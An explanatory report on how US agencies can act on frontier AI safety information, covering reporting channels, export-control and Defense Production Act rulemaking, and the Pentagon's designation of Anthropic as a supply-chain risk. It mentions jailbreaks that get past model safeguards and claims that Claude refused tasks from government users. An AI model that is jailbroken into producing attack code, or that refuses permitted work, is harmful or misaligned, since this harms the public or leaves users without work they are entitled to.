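# Government Powers to Act on Frontier AI Safety Reports

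## How safety information reaches US agencies and what they can do with it

Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and then serve many different applications. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations.

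The companies that build frontier models are usually the first to learn of a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard or an incident, and governments find out second-hand. No federal statute in the United States licenses frontier models, so an agency that receives alarming information about one must look for authority in laws that Congress wrote to cover exports, consumer fraud, wartime production or government purchasing.

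### How the information arrives

Much of the safety information that reaches US agencies comes through testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. Those earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after launch but did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NIST still describes its agreements as voluntary. CAISI was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

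Developers also report voluntarily, either to an agency or publicly. State laws require incident reports. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while the deadline under California's SB 53 varies with severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Whistleblowers can also report, and most of the frameworks in that comparison protect them, though the RAISE Act does not. Outsiders send tips too. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5.

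Apart from the state reports, all of these routes depend on someone choosing to share information. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called voluntary company reports "insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate (LawAI, 2026).

### Who can test, who can order and who can buy

Six federal bodies matter most once safety information reaches the government, and none of them has both testing expertise and general authority to give developers orders.

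CAISI tests models with the developer's consent and cannot restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, and can order a company to get a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, can also test models. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director determines which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold in a classified benchmarking process. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues directives that bind civilian federal agencies but not AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand company records and bring cases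 over unfair or deceptive practices. As a buyer, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can write conditions into its contracts or turn a supplier away.

### From report to remedy

Kolt and colleagues outlined how reporting should work. The developer documents a risk and reports it to a government body, which evaluates the report and chooses a response. The body may consult specialists, ask the developer for more information, run further evaluations or recommend new standards. These four responses gather knowledge or give advice. Changing the conduct of an unwilling developer takes six steps: agencies must receive the information, assess it, decide what should happen, compel the developer to do it, check compliance and allow a review of the decision. Different agencies handle different steps, so they have to share the information.

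By August 2026, it was unclear even to senators who was responsible for each step. On 3 August, five of them asked the administration what standards made a model risky enough to restrict, which agencies evaluated models and decided whether to restrict them, what legal authority they would invoke, and how a company could challenge the result, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

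A lever is a legal or practical means by which an agency can change what a developer does or limit the harm a model can cause. Five tests help to tell whether one is effective:

- Legal reach: does the law cover this developer and this act? Export controls cover transfers abroad and to foreign persons, which leaves out an American company serving American users.
- Speed: can the agency act before the release, or before the harm? A private BIS letter takes effect at once. Notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments before issuing a binding one, is slow.
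- Precision: can the measure remove the danger and leave harmless uses alone?
- Technical capacity: can the people who decide tell a grave flaw from a trivial one, or reach someone who can?
- Reviewability: can the company, and in the end a court, see the reasons and contest them?

Fast actions tend to be harder to review, since a letter that takes effect the same day leaves no time to argue against it first. Technical capacity depends partly on money and independence. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics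 will influence the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the unit more standing and perhaps more money.

The NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which already hold defence contracts and run secure facilities. Outsiders cannot easily judge this objection because the White House did not release the testing framework it finalized in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

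### What existing law allows

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, published in July 2024 by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, is the most complete survey of the available powers. Their short answer is that the government could not track and license frontier models without a new statute. They rank eleven groups of existing authorities from most to least useful, deliberately including some long shots.

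Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Biden's order appears to have relied on it to make developers report on training runs, safety tests and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Before then, officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and never to impose a standing duty to report. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so laboratories could share findings about dangerous capabilities or agree to pause. Title I is far stronger on paper, because it purports to let the president allocate materials and services, which in theory could mean chips only for companies that meet safety requirements. But no president has used the allocation power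 since the end of the Cold War.

Export controls rank second. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. It can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a specific export. Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022, covering certain chips for China and Russia, with immediate effect. The controls also cover deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. They generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restriction, so they mostly do not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The controls also raise a constitutional problem, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules on publishing encryption software as prior restraints on speech. Bullock and colleagues call the law uncertain, but think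 model weights may be easier to restrict than source code because weights instruct a machine and no human can read them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that arises in whole or substantial part abroad. By the survey's count, it was the sole or main statute used in 65 of 71 declared emergencies. A president could, for instance, require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. The act exempts personal communications and "informational materials", but it is unclear whether that exemption covers transfers of model weights.

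Attaching safety terms to federal contracts is less coercive, because a developer can avoid the terms by giving up federal business. Courts have generally let presidents set contract conditions that have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, and the survey predicts that an order putting safety terms into all AI contracts would survive a court challenge. The FTC may act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. It used this power to build up data-security standards through lawsuits, most of which ended in settlements requiring outside audits, and some data settlements forced companies to delete models. This approach works case by case, and commentators have called it an awkward tool for dangers such as weapons development.

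The laws on biological and chemical weapons would be hard to use against an AI developer. Both make it a crime to knowingly help develop such weapons, and both let the government ask a court to stop prohibited conduct before it happens. The Justice Department could argue that releasing a model that helps make a pathogen is knowing assistance. But no one has ever brought such a suit over a dual-use technology, and a developer that released a general-purpose model with safeguards would have a strong argument that it did not knowingly assist anyone. The health and agriculture departments control the possession and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program, which has a broadly worded clause on preventing access by terrorists. The health department reads the clause narrowly, and Bullock and colleagues expect that courts would reject an AI licensing scheme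 based on it alone.

The survey's remaining authorities are weaker still, or act only indirectly:

| Authority | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing computers and data centres in a national emergency | No president has used it, and courts may not accept that it covers AI |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Review of foreign stakes in AI and chip companies | Covers investment and leaves a model's release alone |
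| Atomic Energy Act | Permits or injunctions for models able to produce secret nuclear-weapons data | Free-speech challenges; hard to prove in advance that a developer had reason to expect harm |
| Copyright law | A court order against training on protected works | Unrelated to safety, and Congress would probably step in |
| Antitrust law | Official tolerance of safety agreements between rivals | Depends on companies wanting to agree |

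Several entries have changed since 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, ending its instructions to collect safety reports under the Defense Production Act and to make cloud providers identify foreign customers. The act's six-year term ran to September 2025, so any new use of it depends on a later renewal by Congress. By contrast, applying export controls to a model was mostly theoretical in 2024, but BIS did so in June 2026. In *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*, Miller (2026) reported conference speakers saying that states are also turning to existing statutes, with attorneys general applying privacy and consumer protection law to AI incidents.

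US agencies still have no power to license frontier AI models. Executive Order 14409 expressly declines to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A statute that created one would face constitutional problems, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) traces to the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, with the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's technology chief among its leaders, as the Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new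 ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

### A worked example: ten days before launch

Suppose a developer tells CAISI, ten days before launching a new model, that its staff have found prompts that jailbreak the model into writing working code to attack common software. The developer has a testing agreement and has not yet decided whether to delay the launch.

CAISI knows about the finding because the developer chose to report it. The finding can reach other agencies through TRAINS, a CAISI-led taskforce on AI and national security. NIST says the taskforce began with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The finding may also go straight to the White House. In October, officials there planned to bring in three senior CAISI staff, who would report to the president's science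 adviser and the national cyber director, as CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. BIS learns of the finding if someone in the Commerce Department passes it on. Spencer Fane points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to notify the developer's customers, so they may hear nothing.

CAISI is also the natural agency to assess the jailbreak first. It can reproduce the jailbreak and, more importantly, compare the output with what older models already provide. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but the NSA can test the model on the classified benchmark if the developer takes part in the voluntary framework. That framework offers the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it, so a warning that comes ten days before public launch may well arrive after that period has ended. The NSA's benchmark measures only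 cyber capabilities, so if the jailbreak had elicited help with a pathogen instead, CAISI would have to rely on colleagues in health and energy agencies.

Neither CAISI nor the NSA can order a delay. CISA can tell civilian agencies to patch their systems faster, and the Defense Department can hold back a purchase. The FTC would have a plausible deception case if the developer kept advertising safeguards it knew were broken, but ten days is very little time to investigate and sue.

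The remaining option is BIS, which could send an is-informed letter the same afternoon. The letter's legal basis would have to be control of exports, including deemed exports. On its face, it would leave American users free to try the jailbreak, but a developer that cannot determine its users' nationalities might have to block all of them. If the developer planned to publish the weights, BIS would need to act before the launch, because published software generally falls outside its rules. An order against publication would invite the objection that it is a prior restraint.

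Suppose instead that the developer agrees to wait and repairs the safeguard. CAISI can test the repair, again with the developer's consent. If BIS has sent its letter and the developer thinks the danger is exaggerated, the developer will want to know who can hear its objection and what standard they will apply. The five senators were asking the same thing in August.

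## Rulemaking: the reporting rule and the model-weights rule of 2023 to 2025

A published rule lets developers know before a launch which models the government restricts and why. Between 2023 and 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security worked on two rules for frontier models. The first would have required developers to report every quarter on their training runs and safety tests, but the bureau never finalized it. The second required a licence to export model weights, but the bureau never enforced it.

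### Reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to obtain ongoing reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order's definition, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated in the Federal Register (2024), covers models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

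BIS started collecting information before it had written a rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. According to Bullock and colleagues, Commerce announced on social media within days that companies now had to report "vital information", especially safety test results. They found no further public details of the requirements.

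In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn this single survey into a regular duty. Its head, Alan Estevez, presented the plan in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying defence industries. Either of two activities would have triggered the duty:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
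- acquiring or building a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training

A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which Biden's order had set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the main thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

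A company would first have sent BIS a short notice by email. BIS would then have replied with detailed questions.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of covered activities, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Resubmission of an incomplete filing | 14 days after BIS objects |
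| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Statement that there is nothing to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice, if activity has stopped |

The questions had to cover the company's training activities and plans, who owned the model weights, and the physical and digital security of both. They also had to cover the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and the company's response to those results. Finally, they had to cover any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS was especially interested in tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

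That is much of what an agency would want to know about a frontier model, but the timetable was poorly suited to emergencies. The proposal set no separate deadline for incidents, so a developer that discovered a dangerous capability on 16 April would have had no scheduled filing until 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions on 15 July, the answers would not have been due until 14 August.

### What the Defense Production Act allowed

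BIS based the proposal on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. The section ties these powers to the administration of the Act, whose purpose is to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence.

BIS therefore had to justify safety reports as a source of information about supply. It argued that military equipment and cybersecurity software would soon depend on dual-use foundation models. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building these models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

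If a filing had shown that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, BIS could have asked more questions, but the proposed rule would not have let it delay the launch or order a fix. BIS would have needed another law, such as the export control statute, to do that. The public would probably not have heard about the problem, because the Act forbids publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

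Title I of the Act comes closer to a power to stop a model. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could in theory order a company that failed its safety requirements to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, though they consider this unlikely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the same power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, the kind of use Congress intended.

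Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups argued that the Act did not support even the reports, because it is about production rather than restriction and AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues call these arguments legally dubious, and the text of the Act supports that view. Section 705 expressly covers studies of what the industrial base can do, and a questionnaire does not restrict anyone. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and does not require a national emergency.

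The duration and content of the reports were harder to defend because earlier surveys had been one-off. BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His objection does not bind a court, but it shows how unusual an open-ended reporting duty would have been. Testing whether a model can copy itself also differs from studying industrial capacity, although BIS argued that defence suppliers had to prepare for adversaries who would use such models.

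No court settled the matter. Nobody had sued when Bullock and colleagues wrote, and the order was rescinded soon afterwards. BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) questioned the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The proposal was still not final in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service records that President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which removed the instruction that the proposal was meant to carry out.

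### The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on weights

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Countries in the top tier were exempt from licensing, those in the middle could expect approval, and those in the bottom, including China, could expect refusal.

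The rule also added a new entry to BIS's control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) called these controls the first on exports of AI models. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad or to pass them on within a foreign country. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

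The model-weights rule would have let BIS refuse a licence, a power it lacked under the reporting rule. But the licence requirement depended on the class of model and the movement of its weights, not on whether anyone had found a danger. It also would not have covered the way most people use frontier models. As Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the weights of leading American models generally stay on servers in the United States while customers abroad use them over the internet. A control on moving the weights would do little about a jailbreak that any of those customers could type in.

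### When the weights control ended

BIS repealed the weights control on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) both list ECCN 4E091 among the deletions. For the previous 18 months, the control was still law, but BIS had promised not to enforce it, which is why accounts from the period disagree about it.

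The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May BIS announced in a press release that its officials would not enforce the rule, but the wording left it unclear whether the rule had been rescinded. The web version described the rescission as "announced", while the PDF used the word "initiated". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared the two versions in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told the auditors in January 2026 that it had only begun the rescission process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

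BIS tried once that winter to complete the rulemaking. On 26 February it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, and on 13 March it withdrew the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

The difference between repeal and non-enforcement mattered a month later, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from that June, treats the 2025 press release as a completed repeal and concludes that Commerce probably could not have used the control list. Reddie wrote the same month that ECCN 4E091 existed but was unenforced, and GAO's decision supports that reading. In principle, BIS could have started enforcing the category against every developer of an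 advanced closed model. Instead, it sent one company an is-informed letter, which required no rulemaking or public criteria.

### What a rule offers and what it costs

GAO also found that the press release was itself a rule, because the promise not to enforce applied to every regulated company, had future effect and changed policy. The Congressional Review Act therefore required Commerce to send it to both houses of Congress before it took effect. Commerce skipped this step, after which Congress would have had 60 days to reject the rule under a special procedure. Commerce replied that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion.

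Those steps provide most of the benefits of rulemaking. The reporting proposal published its criteria, so any company could compare a planned training run with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and see whether the rule would cover it. The same threshold would apply to its competitors. BIS asked for comments on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the safe storage of sensitive data before any of the requirements became binding. A finished rule also gives a court something definite to review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally hear challenges only to final actions, meaning those that complete an agency's decision and have legal consequences. Commerce relied on that test when it argued to GAO that its press release was not final.

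Rulemaking is slow. BIS took less than three months to send out its survey but more than ten to propose making it regular. Four months later, when the presidency changed hands, it still had no final rule. The Diffusion Rule was quicker because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS collects comments. But the rule gave companies 120 days to prepare, and the new administration called off enforcement two days before that period ended. BIS began both rules late in a presidential term, and the next president took office before either had changed what any company did.

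A rule is harder to remove than an executive order. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with a signature, but formally removing the Diffusion Rule took a year and a half. The rule's formal survival gave it little practical force, because BIS had stopped applying it. The delay also left companies unsure which parts of the old rule still reflected BIS's views, as Morrison Foerster notes. Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

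### Rulemaking in 2026

The rule that repealed the weights control was written to close that rental route. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. The rule affects models only indirectly. Holland & Knight note that an exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that one of the data centre's customers is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one.

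No part of the rule makes a developer report a dangerous capability, and deleting ECCN 4E091 removed the control-list entry written for frontier-model weights. BIS's other notable change on AI that year also concerned hardware. In January it began to judge licence applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. For the models themselves, the administration chose voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409. A later administration that wants to license weights again will also face the free-speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

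The November rule also shows how quickly BIS can make rules when the White House wants them. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule. It took effect on publication, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but the bill has not become law. The firm also points out a new clause that lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence, so BIS could still impose requirements by private letter.

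## Procurement: the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

Federal agencies can set terms for the AI they buy without a licensing statute. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. This allowed the department to exclude the company from its contracts as a threat to government systems. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and no incident or report of a dangerous capability prompted it.

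### How a contract dispute became a ban

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

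In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its reasons were partly technical. Chief executive Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

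Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on 24 February and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

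Michael's four-page risk memo, dated 2 March, and Hegseth's formal designation, made on 3 March, both came afterwards. Anthropic learned of the designation on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

### Two statutes and whom they bind

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Both require a written determination that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The statutes differ on most other points, as the California order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explain.

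| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
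| Reach | National security systems and equipment bought for them | An agency's contracts for information technology, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Main safeguard | A risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, and an explanation to Congress of the milder options considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay in an emergency |
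| Where the supplier sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, as the government's lawyers conceded in court. The section 4713 designation covers the Pentagon's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the prohibition to all defense contracts. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, MeriTalk reported in April. Civilian agencies may still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

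The ban's limits are less clear for software that a contractor uses for its own internal work. A standard clause in federal purchasing rules, FAR 52.204-30, forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether that covers an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude, and predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether because of the uncertainty.

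### The California case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The other suit, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, challenged the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's contractor ban. Lin suspended all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

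Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk. Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute had reached the press, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin did not think it had shown this.

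The due process ruling depended on a technical mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government later abandoned its original claim and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it, Lin saw no emergency that justified the government acting before Anthropic could reply.

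The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to covert attacks, not to an open argument about contract terms. Hegseth had told Congress nothing about milder options. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no part or had taken only interim steps. The ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

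### The D.C. Circuit case

The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April a three-judge panel declined to suspend it. The panel accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

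On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates a product by training restrictions into Claude, even if its intentions are good. It relied on occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation.

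Lin had examined what appear to be the same events and found little of substance in them. In her account, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

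According to the National Law Review, the majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough, given the urgency. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because the statutes are worded differently and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile, because Lin found retaliation in the same dispute where the D.C. Circuit found none.

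Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, consistent with the surrounding words. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions it disliked. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the law's legislative history also points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority described.

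On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going into December, the section 4713 designation still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon work, while Lin's injunction blocked the other designation and the wider ban.

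### Was the designation justified?

The government's best argument is that a military buyer must know whether its software will work when needed. Training builds some of Claude's restrictions into the model, and nobody can read a model's weights to find every task it will refuse. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the designation. He writes that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations.

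That is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker one for a designation, because the Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The government replied that ending its own contract would leave Claude inside products it bought from other contractors. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include some versions of Claude, so the government's point has some merit.

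The government's conduct is harder to defend. Within a week or so, Hegseth threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defense, declared Anthropic a security risk, and let Michael keep negotiating. By April, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

The precedent may matter more than the dispute itself, because the majority's reading might also make a supply-chain risk of a cloud company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds the example of a logistics firm that will not send staff into a war zone without protection.

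### What contracts could require

A safety condition would normally enter federal purchasing through less dramatic tools.

Testing before purchase is the most promising procurement power. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, its own evaluators and outside cloud companies test the model's security and give it prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic answers questions but does not supervise the tests. A buyer that tests models before approving them could withhold approval until the developer hands over its red-teaming results or fixes a known jailbreak.

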